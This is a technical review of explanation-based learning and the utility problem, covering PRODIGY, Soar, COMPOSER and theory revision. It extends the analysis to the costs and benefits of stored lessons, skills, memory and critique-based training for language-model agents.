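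In the Grid task, Soar must find a path from one point on a grid to another. Tambe and colleagues work through a case in which the goal is four steps away. At each step Soar considers the four neighbouring points, for a total of 16 partial matches. It then learns a chunk, roughly the rule that if a path of four connections leads from the current point to the goal, Soar should prefer the first step on that path.

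To test this chunk, Soar has to find every way of satisfying its conditions. There are 4 ways to match the first connection, 16 to match the first two, 64 for the first three and 256 for all four, which makes 340 partial matches in a single step. The 256 paths end at only 25 different points, so nearly all of this work goes into finding more routes to the same points.

If each of d conditions can match in b ways, there are more than b^d partial matches. Soar's ordinary problem solving can involve searches just as large, but there Soar can use search-control rules to avoid most of the possibilities. The matcher is a fixed procedure that always looks for every match, so a chunk can replace a search that Soar could guide with one that it can't.

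No improvement to the matcher could remove the problem completely. A rule's conditions can describe a network of related objects, and testing the rule then means finding a copy of that network inside the larger one in the program's memory. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Testing the conditions in a better order made the slow chunks two to three times faster to match, but finding the best order could take up to an hour for one rule.

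### Etzioni's theory of when learning pays

Slow matching accounts for the match cost in Minton's formula, but researchers can't use it to predict which domains will yield useful rules. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) argued that PRODIGY succeeded where it could find nonrecursive explanations of its own behaviour.

An explanation is recursive if it proves a statement by way of another statement of the same kind. For example, a robot can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. To clear the bottom block of a tower, the robot must remove the block above, which it must first clear in the same way, and so on to the top. For a tower of five blocks, the explanation repeats this step four times, and the resulting rule covers only towers of five, so other heights need their own rules. As the explanations get longer, the rules take more time to test and apply to fewer problems,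 which lowers their utility. By contrast, explaining why a block can't go on top of itself takes one short step, and the resulting rule holds for towers of any height.

Subramanian and Feldman (1990), in *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories*, reached a compatible conclusion by comparing how much work different ways of using a recursive theory require. They found that forming recursive macro-rules, which combine several steps of reasoning into one, isn't worthwhile without very strong assumptions about future problems.

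If Etzioni was right, PRODIGY's results depended on how each domain was described. He tested this by adding one macro-operator, a sequence of actions packaged as a single action, to the block-stacking domain Blocksworld. This change turned PRODIGY's speedup into a slowdown. Etzioni also predicted that a program could find equally good rules by analysing a domain's description, without solving any training problems. His program STATIC matched PRODIGY in all three of Minton's domains.

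A later experiment suggests that the theory is incomplete. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) kept PRODIGY's procedure for generating rules and varied only the test for accepting them. Accepting every nonrecursive rule gave the worst performance in all three domains tested, including Etzioni's variant of Blocksworld. In another domain, BIN-WORLD, 100 test problems took 346 seconds without learning and more than 6,000 seconds with the nonrecursive rules, mainly because one rule took so long to evaluate. The best rules in these experiments were nonrecursive, as the theory would suggest, but many harmful rules were nonrecursive too.

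STATIC itself had done well on the Blocksworld variant, which Gratch and DeJong attributed to its own method of generating rules. Their result is therefore evidence that nonrecursiveness is not a sufficient test, but it does not establish how good STATIC was.

### What the remedies guarantee

Researchers tried to solve the utility problem by choosing rules more carefully, by making each rule cheaper to test, and by speeding up the matcher. These remedies offer quite different guarantees:

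| Remedy | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility filtering | None, since it relies on rough estimates | Can keep harmful rules |
| Statistical acceptance test | Each accepted rule probably makes the average problem faster | Needs representative training problems, and individual problems may get slower |
| Restricted rule language | The cost of testing a rule grows only in proportion to its number of conditions | The program may need many more rules |
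| Bounded-cost learning | A learned rule costs no more to use than the problem solving it replaces | The rule may rarely apply, and the costs of many rules can add up |
| Faster matching | None in the worst case | A single rule can still be very expensive |

PRODIGY's utility filter made two simplifications. It estimated how much time a rule would save from a single example, which might not be typical, and it ignored the effects of rules on one another. For instance, if two rules would each prevent the same pointless search, the program needs only one of them, but the filter could count the full time saved for both. Gratch and DeJong found that these simplifications could leave PRODIGY with rules that made it as much as ten times slower than before. In BIN-WORLD, the filter failed to remove the very slow rule.

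Their own system, COMPOSER, evaluates rules before it lets them influence the search:

1. COMPOSER solves a training problem and adds any newly learned rules to a list of candidates.
2. While solving further problems, it tests the candidates' conditions but doesn't follow their advice.
3. After each problem, it works out how much search each candidate would have avoided, and subtracts the time spent testing it.
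4. When it is confident enough that a candidate's average utility is negative, it discards the candidate. When it is confident that one or more are positive, it adopts the best of them.
5. After adopting a rule, it throws away its statistics on the other candidates, because their value may have changed.

The number of problems needed for step 4 depends on how much a rule's utility varies. If X is the average utility over n problems and V² is the variance, COMPOSER waits until

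V² / X² < n / a²,

where a is a constant that is larger when the user demands more confidence. A rule that saves about the same amount every time passes quickly. If the spread V is twice as large relative to the average, COMPOSER needs four times as many problems.

With the confidence level set at 90%, COMPOSER beat every other approach in all three domains after 100 training problems. In BIN-WORLD it adopted no rules, apparently because none helped. PALO, a similar method with a stricter guarantee, limits the chance of making any mistake across all the rules it adopts. It adopted nothing within 100 problems, though with far more training it did better than COMPOSER on the Blocksworld variant. Gratch and DeJong had to turn off preference rules in two of the domains because COMPOSER couldn't evaluate them properly. This could have made the comparison unfair, but they checked that PRODIGY also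 did better there without such rules.

A program can try to make slow rules faster to match instead of selecting among them. ULS, the system in *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge*, replaces learned rules with approximations and searches for a good set using their measured utility. Tambe and colleagues wanted a firmer guarantee for Soar. They rejected simply stopping any match that takes too long, because this might disable a rule that controls an external device just when it is needed.

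They restricted the language people use to describe tasks to Soar, so that each attribute of an object can have only one value. A point on the grid can no longer have all four neighbours as values of the attribute "connected", so it has a separate attribute for the neighbour above, below, to the left and to the right. A chunk then describes a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and testing it takes only four partial matches.

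However, this chunk works for only one destination. Soar needs 25 such chunks to cover everything the original chunk covered, but testing all 25 takes 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the original. The advantage grows quickly with distance. For destinations ten steps away, the restricted chunks take 1,210 partial matches in total, compared with about 1.4 million for the single general chunk.

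With the restricted language, chunking made all four problem tasks faster. The run time for Magic-square fell from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds, with no additional chunks. The Eight Puzzle needed 86 chunks instead of 11, and the Grid task needed 142 instead of 17, but both still ran much faster than with the unrestricted chunks. The restriction helps less when there is only one path to each destination, as in a branching tree. Testing the general chunk then involves no duplicate routes, and once Soar has learned a separate chunk for every branch, testing them all can take just as long.

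In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom looked for the stages of learning that add matching work, without changing the language. They followed a short journey across a grid as EBL turned it into a rule, counting partial matches after each stage. The original problem solving took 16. EBL then removed the search-control rules from the explanation, since these affect only how quickly the program finds an answer, not whether the answer is right. This made the learned rule more general, but the matcher now had to explore directions that the program had originally ignored, and the count rose to 20. It then rose to 22 because the new rule treated different routes to the same point separately, whereas the problem solver had merged them. EBL can also add matching work when it flattens a structured explanation into a single list of conditions.

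In each case EBL discards information that the rule doesn't need to be correct but does need to be fast. Kim and Rosenbloom changed the procedure to keep this information, and proved that using a learned rule then never takes more computation than the problem solving it came from. This makes their rules somewhat more specific, though less specific than rules learned with the restricted language. The proof doesn't guarantee that a given rule is useful, because a rule that takes little computation but never applies still has negative utility.

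Even rules that are each quick to match can slow a program down if there are enough of them. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) examined several systems that learn very large numbers of rules, one of which had learned 113,938, and found that the best matching methods of the time did not work well with that many. In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) objected that filtering avoids this slowdown only by preventing a system from learning very much. He set out to make the matcher faster instead.

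The standard method, Rete, saves partial matches from one moment to the next and shares the work of testing conditions that rules have in common. But it still does some work for rules that can't apply. For example, it may check whether a new fact satisfies the second part of a rule even when nothing satisfies the first. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, temporarily disconnects such tests and reconnects them when they could matter again.

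He tried both methods on seven systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules. With Rete, match time rose in proportion to the number of rules in all seven. Rete/UL removed this increase in six systems and reduced it in the seventh, so it eliminated or greatly reduced the utility problem in every system. With 100,000 rules, it was about 100 times faster than Rete. Kim and Rosenbloom thought this work had largely solved the slowdown from large numbers of rules, so they concentrated on individual rules that were slow to match.

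### Too much learning of any kind

The utility problem resembles overfitting, in which a learning program fits accidental patterns in its training data and gets worse at new cases. In *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge*, Holder plotted performance against the amount learned for several kinds of program. He measured accuracy on new examples for decision trees and neural networks, and speed on new problems for a planner that stored its solutions as macro-operators. In most cases, performance rose to a peak and then declined.

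By the end of training, the planner had dropped to 67% of its peak speed in a block-stacking domain and 76% in a robot domain. Most of the decision trees and neural networks kept around 90% or more of their peak accuracy. Holder could have made the planner's figures as low as he liked by letting it learn more macro-operators, so the comparison doesn't show that planners degrade more.

The two problems have more in common than the shape of the curve. A rule's utility depends on which problems come up later, so a planner that trains on unrepresentative problems can acquire rules that don't help elsewhere. COMPOSER's statistical test addresses this risk. But an overfitted decision tree gives wrong answers, while an overloaded planner can still give right ones and takes longer to find them. Holder himself noted that the underlying causes differ.

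He still proposed the same remedy for all the systems, which was to fit a parabola to the performance curve and stop learning at the predicted peak. In tests with decision trees and neural networks, this came close to the best achievable accuracy. He reported no such test for the planner, whose performance curve in the block-stacking domain was erratic.

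## Do stored lessons cost more than they save?

Processing a stored lesson takes computation, as testing a rule did in PRODIGY. Many lessons are for agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. The agent's software normally sends the model the whole prompt at every step, so over 40 steps the model processes the same lesson 40 times.

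The computation needed to read a lesson is at least predictable, because a model does roughly the same amount of work on any 1,000 tokens. No lesson can become slow to read the way some of Soar's chunks became slow to match. However, a lesson in the prompt can change what the model does even when it is irrelevant to the task, whereas a rule in PRODIGY had no influence on the search unless its conditions held.

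### The utility formula for text

Minton's formula set the time a rule saved against the time spent testing it. A stored lesson needs more terms:

utility per task = (p × S) − (L × n × c) − R − E − (q × H)

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p × S | Share of tasks in which the lesson helps × what it then saves | 5% × $2 = 10 cents |
| L × n × c | Tokens in the lesson × calls per task × price per token | 1,000 × 40 × $1 per million = 4 cents |
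| R | Finding the lesson in a store of many | 1 cent |
| E | Extra steps the agent takes because of the lesson | 2 cents |
| q × H | Share of tasks in which the lesson misleads the agent × what the error costs | 1% × $2 = 2 cents |

With these made-up numbers, the lesson's utility is 10 − 4 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 1 cent per task. Reading is the largest cost but also the easiest to reduce. When many calls begin with the same text, a provider can cache its computations on that text and charge less for reusing them. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the utility rises to 4.6 cents. If the lesson also misleads the agent in 4% of tasks instead of 1%, the utility falls to −1.4 cents. So when reading is cheap, a lesson's value depends mainly on how often it helps or does harm.

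### RIMRULE

One recent system cites EBL as the basis for its lessons. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, describe how to turn an agent's failures into a small library of rules:

1. The agent attempts each training question without any rules. The system keeps a trace, or record of the steps, of every failed attempt.
2. A language model compares the failed trace with a correct one. It looks for the original error in reasoning and ignores later errors that followed from it.
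3. The model writes an explanation of the error, and then an if-then rule that leaves out the details of the particular question and tools.
4. The system gives the agent the rule and repeats the same question. It keeps the rule only if the agent does better.
5. The model translates each rule into a fixed vocabulary covering its topic, circumstances, action, priority and type of tool.
6. The system prunes the library.

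In one example, the agent is asked for the first name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It queries a tool for "maternal grandfather" directly, and the tool finds no data. The resulting rule is that for questions about this kind of family relationship, the agent should first identify the relatives in between, such as the mother.

As in EBL, the system explains one example and generalises the explanation, but it has no proof to show how far the rule should extend. The model generalises by following an instruction to leave out details, and step 4 tests the rule only on the question it came from. Two of the published sample rules seem to conflict. For a maternal grandfather, the agent should look up each family link in turn, while for a paternal grandfather it should resolve the relationship directly and avoid unnecessary lookups.

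Pruning follows the principle of minimum description length, which favours the library H that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and of the data:

MDL(H) = α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of training failures, k is the number that the library corrects, and α sets the penalty for length. The system starts with the full library and deletes rules, or widens them from one tool to a category of tools, as long as each edit lowers the total.

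Suppose the library corrects 80 failures out of 100, which makes the second part of the formula 50.0 (using natural logarithms). Deleting a rule that alone corrects one failure raises this by 1.4, to 51.4. If the rule is 20 tokens long and α is 0.05, deleting it saves only 1.0, so the system keeps it. If another rule corrects the same failure, the second part doesn't change and the system deletes the redundant rule. PRODIGY's utility filter could miss such overlap.

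However, the formula can reward the system for deleting a useful rule. Its second part is largest when the library corrects half of the failures, and gets smaller as the library corrects more or fewer than that. If the library corrects only 30 out of 100, losing one correction lowers that part from 61.1 to 60.2. Gao and colleagues reply that pruning starts from a library that already performs well, so deleting useful rules makes the total worse, but they don't report how many failures that library corrects. They do choose α by the resulting accuracy on the training failures, which offers some protection.

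The rules were tested on ToolHop, where each question needs a chain of tool calls, and on BFCL, where the agent must pick the right tool from a large set. The agent was Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta.

| Accuracy of Llama 3.2 | ToolHop | ToolHop, unseen tools | BFCL | BFCL, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| Similar solved examples in the prompt | 29.9% | 37.9% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
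| All generated rules (72 and 151) | 27.6% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| Pruned rules (67 and 121) | 31.1% | 43.1% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
| Rules merged by prompting a model | 27.5% | not reported | 52.1% | not reported |

On ToolHop, pruning 72 rules to 67 raised accuracy by 3.5 points, more than adding the 72 rules had. Asking a language model to merge the rules did not improve on the unpruned library, and it lowered accuracy on BFCL. But the main ToolHop test has only 70 questions, so 3.5 points is between two and three questions. With unseen tools, most of the gain came before pruning.

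The rules also compare well with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on correct traces helped far more than the rules did on the main ToolHop test (43.8%) but less with unseen tools (38.5%). Adding the rules to the fine-tuned model raised these figures to 50.0% and 45.1%.

Rules from one model's failures often helped other models. On ToolHop, Llama 3.2's rules raised the larger Llama 4 from 73.8% to 76.7% and OpenAI's o1-mini from 53.2% to 57.4%. They didn't help GPT-4o, whose score went from 58.1% to 57.4%, well within the margins of error. Rules from GPT-4o's own failures raised its score to 60.3%. On BFCL, however, Llama 3.2's rules raised GPT-4o's score from 71.6% to 75.6%.

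Gao and colleagues retrieve a few relevant rules for each question because they consider it inefficient and noisy to include them all. However, they measured only accuracy and don't report the tokens, time or money used by any version of the system. Their results therefore show that pruned lessons can help, but not whether the gains justify the resources used. On ToolHop, GPT-4o processed Llama 3.2's rules with no gain in accuracy.

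### A playbook that doubles the reading

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured running costs. In its method, ACE, one copy of a model attempts a task, a second critiques the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third adds the lessons as short entries to a "playbook". The first copy then has the whole playbook in its prompt.

The gains were mostly large. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when the critic had no correct answers, because the critic could see whether the agent's code had run. Accuracy in medical diagnosis rose from 75.2% to 90.2%. Llama 3.3 gained only 2.4 points in labelling financial documents. On the same task, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it built its playbook during the test without correct answers.

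In return, the agent had to read more than twice as much on AppWorld, an average of 366,000 tokens per task compared with 172,000 without a playbook. Calls were about 13,600 tokens longer on average, while the number of calls hardly changed (14.7 per task instead of 15.2). Building the playbook took another 39 million tokens, about as many as the agent would read in 230 tasks without one.

Caching makes this less expensive than it looks. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 92% of the tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost of reading by 83% compared with running ACE without caching. But an agent without a playbook can also use the cache, so ACE probably still costs more to run.

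The playbook adds about 195,000 tokens per task, which cost 19.5 cents at $1 per million. By the utility formula, if it raises the success rate by 10 points, it pays for itself when a success is worth more than about $2. That threshold falls to about 20 cents if all the extra tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the price. Most work that people would pay an agent to do is worth more than either amount.

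Having a model summarise the lessons reduces the reading, but summaries can lose lessons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its whole store of advice after each task. After 60 tasks the store contained 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no stored advice. ACE avoids this by adding and editing individual entries. Without that feature, its average gain on the standard AppWorld test was 3.6 points instead of 17.0.

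Keeping full transcripts is no better. *REM* (2026) gave a coding agent the transcript of relevant earlier work. This shortened its runs from 70 turns to 50 but raised the tokens per task (weighted by price) from 452,000 to 768,000, and the agent solved no more tasks. It seems to have relied on the transcript instead of exploring the code. When the researchers reorganised the experience into structured documents, the agent cost less to run than one with no memory. It also solved 27.6% of tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, although with 99 tasks this difference could be chance.

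### Skills and instruction files

Much of the text that people give to agents doesn't come from critiques. Developers write instruction files that describe a software project and how to work on it, and they share "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, for a type of task. Studies of this text are useful here because they compare the same tasks with and without it, and some measure costs that studies of critiques leave out.

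The largest of these drawbacks may be extra work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents real programming tasks with and without instruction files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on another, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of the changes in success rate was significant.

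The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the recommended tools. For example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With model-written files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 5% more steps on the first set of tasks but cost 16% more, so each step was also more expensive on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 22% more reasoning. The extra work did not make more solutions pass the tests. Some of it may still have been worthwhile, since developers can care about a project's style rules even when no test checks them.

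Two studies of skills found very different gains. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), skills written by people with relevant expertise raised the average success rate over 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 98 publicly available programming skills raised the average share of checks passed from 76.6% to 76.9%.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises their average effect. Their tasks also required specialist knowledge that the models often lacked. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and much less in software engineering (11.6). Han and colleagues wrote their tasks to suit each skill, yet they classed only four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect.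 Testing 98 skills at the usual 5% threshold could produce as many as five such results by chance, so the six exceptions are weak evidence as a group.

A few individual cases are convincing. A skill for a configuration library raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations of model and software. Without it, half of the agents' attempts never used the expected library. Another skill lowered the share by 17 points because agents copied its templates even where they conflicted with the task's instructions, for instance by putting files in the wrong place.

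Skills can also save money. In an example from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent needed eight tool calls and $0.51 to create a change request in a business system. With notes from earlier tasks, it needed five calls and $0.34, because the notes gave it field values it had previously found by trial and error. This is one hand-picked task, but it shows when a stored lesson is most likely to save money. The information was specific, the agent couldn't have guessed it, and finding it again would have taken several steps.

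More advice was not always better in SkillsBench. Agents gained 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Exhaustive documentation added only 0.7 points. Skills made the agents worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by recommending a needlessly heavy procedure or displacing a better method that the agents would otherwise have used.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting a task. All three did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. The agents wrote these skills in advance, without a failure or critique to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about lessons like those in RIMRULE and ACE. Some of the loss came from agents that never found the skills they had written.

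### Deciding what to keep

A stored lesson saves nothing if the agent doesn't use it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems built to create reusable tools, one of which, LEGO-Prover, stored mathematical lemmas for use in later proofs. Neither system directly reused what it had learned. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si looked more closely at LEGO-Prover and called for comparisons that give the system without a library the same amount of computation. Although these systems used older models, the advice still applies, because a system with a library may do better only because it also makes more attempts.

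Newer agents also overlook useful text. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested memories of facts, such as a refund agreed earlier between a customer and a shop. Some of these facts changed partway through. A common retrieval method often returned the old and new values together, and even when the right value was in the prompt, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. Adding this kind of retrieval to a store that overwrote old facts made the agent less successful than using the store alone. Putting every earlier conversation in the prompt cost 2.7 times as much as having no memory. Without memory, however, the agent never succeeded on tasks that depended on an earlier fact.

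Choosing what to store matters more as a memory grows. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied a simulated driving agent that imitated its own earlier runs. When the agent stored every run, its mistakes spread to later runs. Storing only runs that passed a strict check made it do worse at first than a version whose memories contained no errors, but it overtook that version after about 2,000 runs.

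To prune a memory the way PRODIGY pruned its rules, a system needs a measure of how useful each entry is. COMPOSER didn't have to follow a rule's advice to calculate how much search the rule would have avoided. Nobody can do this calculation for a paragraph of text, so the agent has to attempt tasks with and without the lesson. If the success rate is about 50% and a lesson raises it by 2 percentage points, detecting the difference reliably takes nearly 10,000 independent attempts of each kind. Comparing attempts at the same tasks reduces that number, but few lessons will ever get such a test.

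*Leto* (2026) is a memory system that keeps and retrieves entries according to their predicted usefulness. It updates those predictions based on how well the agent does. This avoids separate trials, but it applies the same outcome to every entry in the prompt and provides no evidence about entries that the system never retrieves. An entry that helps one agent may not help another. *SkillMaster* (2026) trains an agent to edit its own skills and rewards each edit according to its effect on later tasks. Measuring those effects added 32% to the training time.

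### When the lesson goes into the weights

A model trained on a critique doesn't have to process it again with each new question, and training can even reduce the compute the model uses by shortening its answers. On science questions, the models that Hübotter and colleagues trained by self-distillation, without written feedback, gave answers less than a third as long, on average, as those of models trained with GRPO.

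The cost that replaces matching is interference. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an adjustment that improves one kind of output can make another worse. When a model loses abilities it had before training, researchers call this forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested for it after training Qwen3-8B on programming problems:

| | Programming | Average of four other tests | Creative writing (one of the four) |
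|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 43.5% | 13.7% |
| Self-distillation with feedback | 48.8% | 42.4% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% | 10.8% |
| Imitating successful answers written with feedback | 42.7% | 41.4% | 8.9% |

Self-distillation improved programming the most and reduced performance on other tasks the least. Imitation, which resembles the method Chen and colleagues used with human critiques, reduced it the most, especially in creative writing. The feedback did not include written critiques, so these results are only indirect evidence about them.

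Wang and colleagues trained models on written critiques, so their results come closer. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 91.6% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, one of their benchmarks. Training it to imitate unchecked answers from their dataset lowered this to 77.4%, while training it on critiques of those answers left it at 90.9%. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, imitation lowered the score from 85.4% to 59.5%, and critiques raised it to 88.8%. In these cases, training on critiques preserved an existing skill much better than imitating poor answers did, but the skill was in maths, the main subject of the training.

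Outside maths, Wang and colleagues found that critique training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at following instructions. However, they started from a version that had not yet had the usual instruction training, so it had little of that ability to lose. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) reports no loss of general ability after reinforcement learning with a critic's judgements, but that method rewards the model for good answers rather than training it on the text of the critiques.

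Studies of other kinds of training show that forgetting can be severe. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning on a series of tasks cut a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while reinforcement learning preserved general abilities. If critiques behave like other training data, how much a model forgets may depend more on the training method than on the critiques.

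No one seems to have tested this directly. Doing so would mean training one copy of a broadly capable model on written critiques and another on scores for the same outputs, then comparing the two on unrelated tasks.

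## What happened when the domain theory was wrong?

The rules that slowed PRODIGY and Soar down were usually true. EBL can also learn false rules, because it derives every rule from its domain theory. If one premise of that theory is false, a program can validly prove a false rule, and checking the proof's logic won't reveal the mistake.

The stacking rule learned from the box and the end table can go wrong in this way. It allows anything that weighs less than 5 to be stacked on an end table, because the theory gives end tables a default weight of 5. If a wicker end table weighs only 2, a box that weighs 3 satisfies the rule even though it is heavier than the table. The training example did not expose this error, because its box weighed only 0.1 and would have been safe on the wicker table too.

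Further examples wouldn't help, since the program would explain each one from the same theory. A similarity-based learner given several examples of wicker tables collapsing would have some evidence against its rule, but EBL has no step that uses such evidence. One false premise can also spoil many rules, since many explanations may rely on it. Soar's chunks likewise inherit errors from the rules used to solve the subproblem.

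### Four kinds of faulty theory

Mitchell and colleagues described incomplete, inconsistent and intractable theories. A theory can also be incorrect, such as one that gives the wrong weight for a wicker table.

| Fault | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The program can't prove something true | Economic theory is not enough to prove why a particular share doubled in price within a year |
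| Incorrect | The program can prove something false | By default, the wicker table weighs 5 |
| Inconsistent | The program can prove contradictory things | The wicker table has volume 10 and density 0.2, so it weighs 2, but by default it weighs 5. A box that weighs 3 is both lighter and heavier than the table |
| Intractable | A proof exists, but finding it would take far too long | The rules of chess determine whether an opening move leads to at least a draw |

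Incorrect theories are the hardest to detect because the program still produces a proof, and it looks like any other. An inconsistent theory can also escape notice if the program stops at the first proof it finds. When a theory is incomplete or intractable, the program fails to produce a proof, which somebody is likely to notice.

An incomplete theory can still be useful. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a weak theory of economics suggests a company's cash reserves might affect its share price, and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't. A program couldn't build a proof from this, but could use it to help decide which features to look at.

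Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, discussed how a system could recognise these faults and proposed that it design experiments to correct them. In the stacking example, the system could weigh the table.

### Chess

The rules of chess are short, exact and complete, so their only flaw as a domain theory is that proofs take too long. People therefore use approximations, such as the principle that a king surrounded by many friendly pieces is safe. These are quick to apply but sometimes false, so a program that adopts them replaces an intractable theory with an incorrect one. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how a program could judge when an approximation was safe to use for future research.

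Chess is also difficult because, to prove that a position is won, a program must show that none of the opponent's replies will save the game. A new position may allow replies that were impossible in the training example. According to Schrödl's *Explanation-Based Generalization in Game Playing*, earlier programs gave up either generality or correctness. One worked only for positions where a player could make two threats that the opponent couldn't block at the same time. Another considered a single line of play and refined its rules after they failed.

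Schrödl avoided both compromises by extending EBL to handle negation, so that a program could reason that a position is won if some move leads to a position that the opponent can't win. He tested this on endings with a king and rook against a king and knight. From one example of a win in three moves (two by the winner and one by the loser), the program learned a rule that recognised 186 out of 1,000 other such positions. After six examples, it recognised 90% of them. It missed some wins but never classified a position as won when it wasn't. However, these endings have only four pieces, and Schrödl couldn't fully study wins of more than five moves on his computers.

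### Why theories were brittle

A domain theory is brittle if it works well on the cases its author had in mind but fails on others. PRODIGY largely avoided this problem. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, noted that its domains were simple micro-worlds. In a simulated world of blocks, the researchers decide what happens when the robot lifts one, so their theory can be exactly right. A theory of real blocks could fail if, for example, one were glued to the table. PRODIGY's theory also covered the planner itself, and a program that people have designed is much easier to describe completely than a kitchen or a hospital.

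One precaution was to add exceptions to the learned rules. Ellman describes a program by Patrick Winston and others that learned to recognise cups from their physical features. Its rule classified a light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow as a cup, unless there was reason to think that it wasn't stable, liftable, graspable or open. The exceptions keep the program from applying the rule to a cup with a broken handle, but only if it has some other way of finding out that nobody can grasp the cup.

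The alternative was to write a more complete theory. Towell and Shavlik warn in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that this may take thousands of interacting rules. Such a theory can be intolerably slow to use, and the side effects of correcting a rule become hard to predict.

Rewriting experts' knowledge as strict logic could also make it much less accurate. Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, used an expert's rules for diagnosing 19 diseases of soybean plants. The original rules gave each symptom a weight, and the diagnosis was the disease with the highest total score. These rules had been right 73% of the time in an earlier study. Mooney and Ourston kept only the important symptoms and turned the rules into ordinary if-then statements, which were right 12.3% of the time.

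Part of this loss came from leaving out the weaker symptoms. But Mooney and Ourston also tried the same if-then rules without requiring a complete and unique proof. When a plant's symptoms didn't prove any disease, they chose the disease that came closest to being proved, and when the symptoms proved several, they chose the one that accounted for the most symptoms. This raised accuracy to 51%, so requiring a complete and unique proof was responsible for nearly 39 points of the loss.

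### Revising the rules

Mooney and Ourston's system, EITHER, uses examples with known answers to correct a theory. It can repair a theory that is too narrow because it lacks a rule or has a rule with an unnecessary condition, and one that is too broad because it has a false rule or a rule that lacks a condition.

They illustrate the method with another theory of cups. A cup must be graspable, among other things, and an object is graspable if it has a handle, if it is narrow and made of styrofoam, or if it is narrow and ceramic. Suppose the author forgets the rule about handles. EITHER then works as follows:

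1. It tries to prove that each training example belongs to its correct category. It fails for two cups that have handles but aren't narrow.
2. It looks for the smallest change that would complete the missing proofs. Both would succeed if ceramic objects didn't have to be narrow.
3. It tests this change on the other examples. An object that isn't a cup would now count as one, so EITHER rejects the change.
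4. It looks instead for a feature that separates the two cups from the objects that aren't cups. The only single feature that does so is the handle, so EITHER adds the rule that an object with a handle is graspable.

The main test concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. A biologist had used published research to draw up a theory with 11 rules, which required particular sequences at particular positions. The theory classified all 106 sequences in Mooney and Ourston's data as non-promoters, though 53 of them were promoters, so it did no better than guessing.

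After 80 training examples, EITHER's revised theory was about 35 percentage points more accurate than the original. ID3, a program that learns decision trees without any theory, needed over 60 more examples than EITHER to reach 75% accuracy. The original theory was therefore very useful, even though it had failed to identify a single promoter. One of EITHER's revisions dropped a requirement about the DNA's conformation, or shape. The biologist agreed that including it had little justification.

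On soybean diseases, revision with 100 examples raised accuracy from 51% to about 77%. This is only slightly better than the original weighted rules' 73%, although the tests were not identical. Much of the learning may have recovered what the translation into logic had lost. A later system, RAPTURE, kept numerical weights on its rules and adjusted them during training. Mooney and Shavlik (2021) report in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that it also improved soybean diagnosis.

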